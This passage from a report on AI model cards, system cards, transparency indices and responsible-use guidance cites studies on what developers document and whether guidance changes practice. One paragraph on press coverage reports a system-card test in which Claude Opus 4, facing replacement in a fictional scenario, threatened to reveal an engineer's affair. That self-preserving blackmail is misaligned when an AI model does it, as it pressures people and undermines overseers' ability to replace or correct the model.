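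A developer who needs a model for a small app is unlikely to read a 120-page system card, so system cards probably matter more to specialists. Most research on what developers write and users read concerns the shorter model cards.

### What developers write

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) is a large study of short model cards. On 1 October 2022, Hugging Face held 74,970 models, of which 32,111 (43%) had a card and accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers searched the cards for keywords that marked each section.

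| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most-downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers usually described how they had trained a model but seldom what it did badly. Because most models had no card, only about 7% of the models on the site had a limitations section. The share of cards with such a section was also falling.

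These figures probably make the cards look more complete than they are, because a keyword search counts empty sections along with useful ones. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) reports a manual check of 378 cards on the same site. More than half had a heading for intended use, but this was among the sections that developers most often left empty.

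Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2022) read 132 documents for *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, including cards from Hugging Face, GitHub and large companies. Only 32% listed uses to avoid, 35% discussed ethics at all, and fewer than 10% gave any measurements to support the discussion. The documentation was often vague. Developers at one company wrote that they had tried to avoid bias by leaving out demographic data, but didn't say which data or whether they had tested the model for bias. Nvidia's card for a program that detects people in images was much more useful because it warned that the program might miss anyone who was smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, more than 20% hidden or in poor light.

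Hugging Face displays the description files of thousands of models under the label "Model card" and offers training on how to write one, but it didn't check the contents. The label didn't make these files more informative. Bhat and colleagues found that they contained about as much information as GitHub pages that didn't mention model cards. Companies and GitHub developers who had chosen to write a card tended to include more.

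### Prompting developers as they work

Bhat and colleagues argued that encouragement has to come while developers are still building the model. They made DocML, an add-on for the notebook software in which many data scientists write code. A panel beside the code lists the sections of a card, with a short explanation of each and links to good examples. If someone exports a card with empty sections, DocML shows a message identifying those sections.

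The researchers randomly split 16 people who had built models before into two groups of eight, and gave one group DocML. Everyone had heard about model cards beforehand. In two tasks of about 20 minutes, each person chose a model and improved its poor documentation, then built another model and updated the card. Three of the eight people with DocML wrote something about ethics, such as a note that the model used people's race, while none of those without it did. With groups this small, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five.

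DocML didn't make the cards more accurate. Everyone started from a card that contradicted the code in three places. The eight people with DocML corrected nine of their 24 contradictions, and the eight without it corrected ten. The experiment also couldn't test whether the panel reminds people who would otherwise forget about cards, because the researchers had just reminded everybody.

This is weak evidence that filling in a card makes developers notice ethical problems, and none of the 16 had to decide whether to release a model. Other studies suggest that developers often avoid this part of the work. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) cites interviews in which developers were selective about which ethical issues they documented. In *Navigating Uncertainties* (2025), a developer said his organisation's ethics team had helped write the section on bias and risks, the only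 part developers hadn't written. The ethics team had tested the model by trying to make it produce offensive text, so users probably got a better card, but the developers missed the reflection the card was supposed to prompt. The same could happen when a language model drafts the card.

### Cards and downloads

Liang and colleagues also tested whether a better card changes how many people use a model. They chose 42 popular models with no card or one of 100 words or fewer. A Hugging Face employee on the research team wrote each of them a detailed card of about 600 words, which took about 40 minutes. The team posted 26 of the cards in the week of 7 November 2022 and the other 16 a week later. They then compared these models' weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after posting with those of 92 similar models that they had left alone.

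Downloads of the 16 models rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), with no significant change in the comparison models. Downloads of the 26 models rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% for their comparison models. Thanksgiving, which Liang and colleagues suggest may have hidden an effect on the 26, fell on 24 November, within three weeks of both postings, so it doesn't explain why the results differed. The new cards may have increased downloads, but the evidence is mixed.

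Even a reliable increase in downloads would not show that people were using the models more safely, because an effective warning can reduce downloads. Suppose 1,000 people a week download a model that sorts photographs of skin, and 100 of them want it for diagnosis, which it is not suitable for. If a clear warning led 60 of those 100 not to download it, downloads would fall by 6%. A card with sample code and no warning might raise downloads by 20%, and about 20 of the 200 extra users would probably want the model for diagnosis.

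A download also doesn't show that anyone read the card, because automated scripts fetch models too. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) mention this problem in *Learning From the Best*, a study of 66,909 Hugging Face models. Cards for the most-downloaded tenth had a median of 451 words, about twice as many as cards for the unpopular models. The researchers don't claim that longer cards cause popularity, since well-known organisations may write more. Of the 18 popular cards they examined closely, 17 contained sample code and 12 covered intended uses, limitations, risks or misuse.

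### Who reads the limitations

Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 400 people between October 2025 and April 2026 for *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*.

| Group | People surveyed | Aware of model cards | Aware of system cards | Say current transparency meets their needs very well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End users | 250 | 32% | 29% | 28% |
| People who build AI products | 94 | 76% | 73% | 53% |
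| Policymakers and policy experts | 56 | 70% | 68% | 49% |

These figures are an upper limit on readership, since people can know about model cards without opening one. The researchers found many of the policymakers through acquaintances, and these policymakers may be better informed than most.

People seem to want to know a model's limits more when the stakes are higher. Smith and colleagues asked people to pick the three most useful kinds of information in different situations. Among end users, 12% picked limits on use for an ordinary question and 44% for a health question. Among builders, 15% picked them for the ordinary question and 38% for choosing a model for a product. These survey answers may overstate how much people would use the information, since people also overstate how often they read privacy policies.

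Engineers have quicker ways to choose a model than reading about its limits. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) reports from interviews that engineers commonly picked models from companies such as Google and Meta because they expected the training data to be clean and the models easy to adapt. A participant in *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) doubted that many people would read a whole card in advance, and said that some turn to documentation only when they run into a problem. By then they may already have built the model into a product.

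Documentation can help people who have it in front of them. In a 2021 experiment by Boyd, 23 machine learning engineers thought aloud while they worked with a dataset that had deliberate ethical problems. Eleven had a datasheet, the equivalent of a model card for data. They opened it and raised ethical issues earlier and more often than the engineers without one. Length matters too. In *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), people who used a short card on an AI system's risks and benefits did better work than those who used a long report. Developers rated the card's usability at 67 out of 100 and the report's at 59, though some participants found the card too simple for complex decisions.

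None of these researchers checked whether readers later kept to the limits they had read about. The closest evidence is on licences. Jewitt and colleagues found that developers often dropped restrictive terms when they built a model into an application, which suggests that many don't pay close attention to the conditions attached to a model.

### Recent audits

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports on 100 Hugging Face model cards. More than 90% covered the model's design, its test scores and the computing power it needs. About 60% covered out-of-scope uses, and about 20% covered how to interpret the model's decisions. These rates are much higher than those Liang and colleagues found, but the sample of 100 may have included a larger share of well-documented models.

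An audit can also miss information that developers published elsewhere. *ES-Trace* (2026) covers 26 models that write code. None of their cards used Hugging Face's field for carbon emissions, but some developers had given environmental figures in technical papers. Following the cards' links added little information about the workers who prepare training data, because most developers hadn't described those workers anywhere. A linked paper may be enough for an auditor, but a user in a hurry probably won't open it.

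Some widely used products have no public model card. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) reports an audit of 14 image and video generators for information on child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Only the cards for OpenAI's two Sora models had sections on CSAM, and the researchers found no public card for Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika or Luma. They caution that a missing card doesn't mean a company has no safeguards.

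*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers companies' disclosures more broadly. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, from the sources of their training data to how people use their models. The average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

Scores fell partly because the researchers replaced many indicators and made several others stricter, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the index's website. They also scored four companies for the first time, but this doesn't account for the whole fall, because the six companies whose scores fell lost an average of 15.5 points each, with Mistral down 37 and Meta down 29. Some companies also became less open. In 2024, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it had used for training, but in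 2025 it did not.

### What a template can supply

Templates and prompts seem to affect whether a card or a section exists more than whether its contents are useful. In the study by Liang and colleagues, 85% of the environmental impact sections came from tools that build a model and automatically write part of its card. Software can fill in a figure that it can measure, but a warning that a hospital might misuse a model depends on somebody having thought about hospitals.

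A platform that hosts models could add more of the facts to model cards itself. For example, Hugging Face could run a standard test on each new speech recognition model and add its error rates for different accents to the card. Model creators would probably fill a compulsory limitations box with stock phrases. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) quotes the card for Falcon 180B, a large language model, which rules out production use "without adequate assessment of risks and mitigation". A developer can't tell from that which risks to assess.

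Another problem is that many developers adapt someone else's model and may reuse its card. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* proposes a separate safety card for adapted models. Developers could refer to the original model's card but not copy it word for word, and they would have to repeat the safety tests after any significant change. This would take far more work than filling in a template, and the proposal includes no way to enforce it.

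### Readers who can apply pressure

A card can still affect people who never open it if one reader has enough influence over the developer. A hospital group could refuse to buy any diagnostic model whose card lacks separate results for each age group. If the developer ran the tests and fixed the problems they revealed, other customers would benefit too.

Public bodies have started to compare models' documentation. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scores the documentation of 39 models against 21 questions based on the European Union's AI Act. The models averaged 64% of the available points. The Swiss model Apertus 70B, whose developers designed it with the Act in mind, scored highest, at 90%. A procurement officer could use the scores to choose between models without reading the documentation for each one.

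Business customers may already have some influence on transparency. The three companies with the highest transparency scores in 2025 sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues also found that five of the biggest developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, scored in the middle, and suspect that these companies want to avoid a low ranking but gain little from a high one. With only 13 companies, other explanations are possible, such as some companies fearing more lawsuits than others.

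Asking companies directly has had a clearer effect. The index's average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, after the researchers began asking companies to report on themselves. The companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. In 2025, however, six of the 13 companies did not submit a report. The index also measures openness rather than safety, so a company can earn points by describing poor practice in detail.

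Journalists read system cards for news. When Anthropic published its card for Claude Opus 4, news outlets around the world reported a test in which the model, facing replacement in a fictional office scenario, threatened to reveal an engineer's affair. A company that published nothing would have avoided those headlines, so such coverage could discourage disclosure unless journalists and regulators also criticise companies that publish no card. Reporters did so after Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a card, pointing out that it had promised to publish such information. Google published a short card in mid-April, but it had already said that one would follow, so the criticism may only have sped up the card's release.

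## Responsible-use guides

Responsible-use guides consist mainly of advice, unlike model cards. They range from a government framework with 72 recommended outcomes to the one-line notice under a chatbot's text box.

### What the guides recommend

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as voluntary guidance for any organisation that builds or uses AI. Its four parts are deciding who is responsible for risk ("govern"), working out whom a system could harm and how ("map"), testing for those harms ("measure") and dealing with them in order of priority ("manage"). One recommended outcome is that the organisation has evaluated fairness and bias and documented the results. To achieve this, a team still has to choose a measure of fairness, which groups to compare and how large a gap to accept.

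NIST could hardly have chosen a measure that suits both a bank and a hospital. But advice for whole organisations may never reach the people who build the product. The startup that Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos studied was already certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certificate shows that a company has processes for governing AI, but its developers may still not know what a particular product must log or disclose. The workshop was meant to close that gap.

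Google wrote its *People + AI Guidebook* for product teams. It has chapters on subjects such as explaining a system's decisions and recovering from its errors, along with case studies and a workshop kit. Its examples come from three made-up apps, one each for running, identifying plants and learning. One piece of advice is to emphasise an app's benefits to users rather than the technology behind it.

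Microsoft's guide for the same readers is much shorter. Its researchers reduced 168 candidate guidelines to 18 rules of about three to ten words, each starting with a verb, according to *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines* (2020).

Guides for users vary just as much. The British government's AI playbook for civil servants, published in February 2025, has ten principles, including keeping meaningful human control at the right stages. Professional bodies can be more exact because their members do similar work. The Maryland bar's website, for example, tells lawyers to check every citation and read the cases they cite.

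| Guide | Example of its advice | What the reader still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Evaluate fairness and bias, and document the results | Which groups, which measure and how large a gap is acceptable |
| *People + AI Guidebook* | Emphasise the benefits to users | What the benefits are, and how to show them |
| British government playbook | Keep meaningful human control at the right stages | Which stages, and what counts as control |
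| Maryland bar's website | Check every citation and read the cases | Very little |
| ChatGPT's notice | ChatGPT can make mistakes | What to check, and how |

### Reported usefulness and observed change

In their review, Deng and colleagues credit the Guidebook with showing product teams risks they had overlooked. That finding comes from *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines* (Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2023), which is based on interviews with 31 designers, researchers and product managers on 23 teams. Most recalled using the Guidebook to influence a product decision. Some had known nothing about the design problems that AI creates, such as what to tell users when the system is wrong.

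The interviewees also used the Guidebook in ways the researchers hadn't expected. One gave a talk based on it to 60 to 80 colleagues. Eleven of the 23 teams had written their own guidance, using the Guidebook as a benchmark, because they wanted examples from their own field. A medical software designer, for instance, wanted examples from medical imaging. Several interviewees cited the Guidebook to win arguments, much as Michigan's nurses relied on the evidence behind the catheter precautions. A product manager said that without agreed principles, the design of a feature comes down to personal preference.

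Yildirim and colleagues recruited only people who had used the Guidebook, so the interviews can't show how many designers ignore it. Sixteen of the 31 participants worked at Google. Two of the researchers had helped develop the Guidebook, although neither did the interviews. The team couldn't recruit any engineers or data scientists. Participants often believed their products had improved, but several said they struggled to measure the effect. Most became aware of problems only during testing or after launch, when changes cost more.

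There is better evidence that such advice is worth following. *Measuring User Experience Inclusivity in Human-AI Interaction via Five User Problem-Solving Styles* (2021) describes 18 experiments, one for each of Microsoft's guidelines, with 1,043 people. Everyone read about one product that followed the guideline and one that broke it. In the 16 experiments that worked as planned, people generally rated the product that followed the guideline as more useful. But they only read descriptions, and the experiments didn't test whether giving a team the guidelines leads it to build a better product.

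*Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compared 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including governments, the United Nations and charities, with 130 AI practitioners' accounts of their own work on a specific system. Twenty-six of the organisations recommended involving outsiders to give people affected by AI more say over it. Only 11% of the practitioners gave that as a reason for involving anybody, while 58% wanted to understand people's needs and 48% wanted to make the product easier to use.

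| Group | Practitioners who said their system affects the group | Practitioners who involved the group |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 28% | 4% |
| People who are affected but don't use the system | 32% | 11% |

When practitioners did consult outsiders, they mostly asked them to try a prototype or test how easy it was to use. By then the team had usually decided what the system was for. Eight of the ten practitioners Kallina and colleagues interviewed said that what they learned from outsiders could conflict with their employer's commercial interests. One had reported serious risks to a vulnerable group and found that managers cared mainly about bad press.

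The survey shows a large gap between advice and practice, but not which of Pathman's steps is responsible. Some practitioners may never have seen the documents, while others may have agreed with them but lacked the budget to follow them. Practice could also have been worse without the guidance. Most of the sample (99 of 130) came from Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers. Prolific had no filter for AI practitioners, so the researchers relied on screening questions to identify them.

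None of these studies observed a team before and after it received a guide.

### Fairness checklists

Pilots and surgeons have misused or ignored checklists that other people wrote for them, even though a checklist should be easier to follow than a set of principles. After several airline crashes in the 1980s, researchers found that aircraft manufacturers had often written the checklists and airlines had seldom adapted them. Pilots skipped items that seemed to repeat other checks, or ran several together, and so missed critical steps. Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) recount this history in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, and involved practitioners from the start to avoid the same mistake.

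Researchers worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. While holding 14 interviews, they drafted a checklist based on existing ones and earlier research, covering a system from the first idea to maintenance after launch. In workshops, 38 people then marked which items would be easy or difficult and suggested changes. Most existing AI ethics checklists consisted of yes-or-no questions, which can make a hard judgement look like a simple matter of compliance. The researchers thought AI teams had more to learn from structural engineers, who use checklists to make sure the right people have met and discussed the risks.

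The practitioners said that fairness work in their companies depended on a few enthusiasts. They thought a checklist could give those people official backing if it fitted the team's routine and managers supported it.

Practitioners helped design the checklist, but it still needed adapting later. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (2024), Madaio, Chen and colleagues asked 13 practitioners from seven organisations to adapt it to their own projects while thinking aloud. One item was to consider whom a system gives power to or takes power from. A participant who loved the question expected colleagues to respond, "Well, what do I do about that?" Somebody has to turn such an item into a task, assign it to someone and set a deadline.

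Most participants expected a project or product manager to do this, with help from data scientists. Few knew who would decide whether the team had completed an item. Some wanted to add the checklist to their existing privacy review because colleagues were tired of reviews, but this could lead teams to treat fairness as part of privacy.

The effort of adapting a checklist can also be useful. One manager's team already used a different ethics checklist and discussed it at the start of each project. If someone later asked why a health model used patients' race, the manager could point out that the team had agreed to include it to measure unequal results. But only three of the 13 had used the researchers' fairness checklist before, so most were describing how they would use it. Neither study measured whether teams that used the checklist built fairer systems.

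### Does specific wording help?

Doctors follow clear recommendations far more often than vague ones. *Attributes of clinical guidelines that influence use of guidelines in general practice* (Grol, Dalhuijsen and colleagues, 1998) analysed 12,880 decisions by 61 Dutch family doctors, covering 47 recommendations from ten national guidelines. Overall, the doctors followed the recommendations in 61% of decisions.

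| Type of recommendation | Followed | Followed when the recommendation was not of this type |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 36% | 67% |
| Controversial | 35% | 68% |
| Required a change in routine | 44% | 67% |

The gap of 31 percentage points in adherence between clear and vague recommendations is many times the effect of sending doctors a document. But this wasn't a trial, so wording may not explain the whole gap. Guideline committees may write vaguely when they disagree or the evidence is poor, and doctors would doubt those recommendations even if they were clearly worded. Vague recommendations also accounted for only 18% of the decisions, so if doctors had followed them as often as the clear ones, overall adherence would have risen only from 61% to about 67%. AI guidance probably contains a larger share of vague recommendations, so its publishers may have more to gain from clearer wording.

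Practitioners ask for more specific guidance. *RAI Guidelines* (2023) interviewed ten people at a large technology company, who wanted guidelines broken into smaller pieces and a way to look back and check whether a project had followed them.

The European Commission's expert group on AI supplies a typical vague recommendation, which Kallina and colleagues quote. It advises organisations to collect "regular feedback even after deployment". A letting agency that uses AI to rank tenants could rewrite it like this:

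> On the first Monday of each month, the lettings manager phones ten applicants whom the tool ranked in the bottom fifth the previous month. She asks each one whether the agency's information about them was correct and enters the answer in the complaints log. By the 15th, the branch director reads the log, phones two of the ten to confirm the calls took place, and has a person reassess anyone whose information was wrong. If the log has fewer than ten entries, the branch stops using the tool until there are ten.

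The rewritten version specifies who acts, when, and how someone else will check. At five minutes a call, it would take the manager less than an hour a month. It would also be useless to a hospital, so the expert group could not have published it. A publisher could instead print the recommendation with blanks for the person responsible, the number of people to ask, the date and the person who checks. A manager could fill them in within a few minutes, and an auditor could see at once if nobody had.

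### Training and warnings for people who use AI

Few controlled experiments have tested guidance for AI users, and most participants have been students or online volunteers, not employees. Puppart and Aru (2025) tested a short text in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. They randomly assigned students in their last year of high school to a control group or to a group that read about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it. The students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong.

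Students adopted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions, and the text did not significantly reduce this, but it did make them ignore correct suggestions more often. A warning is useful only if it helps people tell good answers from bad ones. If a chatbot gets 90 of 100 answers right, and a warning leads people to reject one more answer in ten regardless of quality, they would avoid one mistake and reject nine correct answers.

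In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025), 400 people answered logic and estimation questions alone, then answered again after seeing a language model's advice. The researchers added a disclaimer to the advice, highlighted the uncertain parts or left the final answer implicit. These measures reduced reliance on wrong advice but generally didn't make people better at judging when to rely on the model. In some cases, people became more confident after making the wrong choice.

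Warnings about a particular answer may work better. Kim and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people medical questions and answers from an imaginary AI search engine. When the answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the system less often and got more questions right. Impersonal versions, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant.

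A warning can also tell people about a chatbot's purpose. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a four-sentence warning that language models can be biased and that someone may have prompted them to persuade. A second study added a version that identified the side the chatbot was instructed to argue for. The researchers report that the intervention helped protect people from political persuasion. But only someone who knows a chatbot's instructions can write the more specific warning, and an operator that wants to manipulate people has no reason to publish it.

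Disclaimers might even increase trust. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study of disclaimers in finance and medicine, argues that people may take "this may be inaccurate" as a sign of honesty and become overconfident. Similarly, in the Zurich phishing trial, the lesson page made some staff feel protected. But in the experiments by Puppart and Aru and by Bo and colleagues, general guidance and disclaimers did not make people accept more wrong answers.

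Users seem to be tired of general warnings. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) reports that people, most of whom already knew that AI makes mistakes, gave low ratings to phrases such as "AI can make mistakes" and preferred direct requests such as "double-check for accuracy". The researchers advise companies not to repeat the same statement after every prompt. These findings are about preferences, and a phrase that people like may not lead them to check anything.

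Longer training has shown more promise. *How AI Literacy Changes Student Use of AI*, from AI for Education, summarises a study by Clerc and colleagues in which 76 pupils aged 13 to 15 attended a two-hour workshop and 40 did not. The workshop covered how language models work and fail, and gave practical advice on writing prompts and judging answers. Two days later, both groups worked on six science tasks with an AI tool. The trained pupils showed less uncritical reliance on the tool, and more often reworded their questions or asked follow-up questions. If the researchers assigned whole classes to the workshop, as school studies often do, differences between teachers may explain some of this. The effects may also not last, since the study tested pupils after only two days and the effects of phishing training fade quickly.

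A higher score on an AI literacy questionnaire doesn't show that someone has become harder to mislead. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who role-played training a language model scored 55.2 for AI literacy, against 51.4 in the control group, but the two groups' scores for recognising AI persuasion and for resisting its influence did not differ significantly.

### The AI literacy duty in European law

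Since 2 February 2025, Article 4 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide AI systems, and organisations that use them at work, to make sure their staff have sufficient AI literacy. The requirement applies to firms of every size and to both low-risk and high-risk systems. Employers will mostly meet this legal duty with guidance and training.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, weakened the duty. Organisations previously had to ensure "a sufficient level" of literacy, and now have to take measures to support its development. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that they no longer have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level of competence. A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls the change a compromise between the EU's Council, which wanted to make literacy efforts voluntary, and the European Parliament, which wanted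 more detailed requirements.

National authorities have been able to enforce the AI literacy duty in Article 4 of the EU AI Act since 2 August 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Article 4 AI Literacy*. The Act sets no specific fine for breaching Article 4 and leaves penalties to member states, as the compliance vendor Provimedia explained shortly before the amendment took effect.

The old duty was hard to test because nobody had defined what level was sufficient. The new one is easier to meet and to check, but a firm can comply by running a course that changes nothing. Provimedia advises that a certificate is voluntary but gives an employer dated proof of training, so buying a course and filing the certificates is an obvious response. All staff at UC San Diego Health took an annual security course, and those who had taken it recently clicked on phishing emails as often as everyone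 else.

There seems to be no systematic survey yet of what firms have done to comply with Article 4. The German startup's workshop on the AI Act would probably count as a step towards compliance, but the governance officer drew none of his 14 requirements from that article. He chose the articles that mattered most to developers and left out duties that fell mainly on the company's leaders.

An employer that has to train everyone anyway could cheaply test whether its course works. It could train a random half of its offices in January and the rest in June, and in the months between compare how often staff in each half send AI-written letters unedited.
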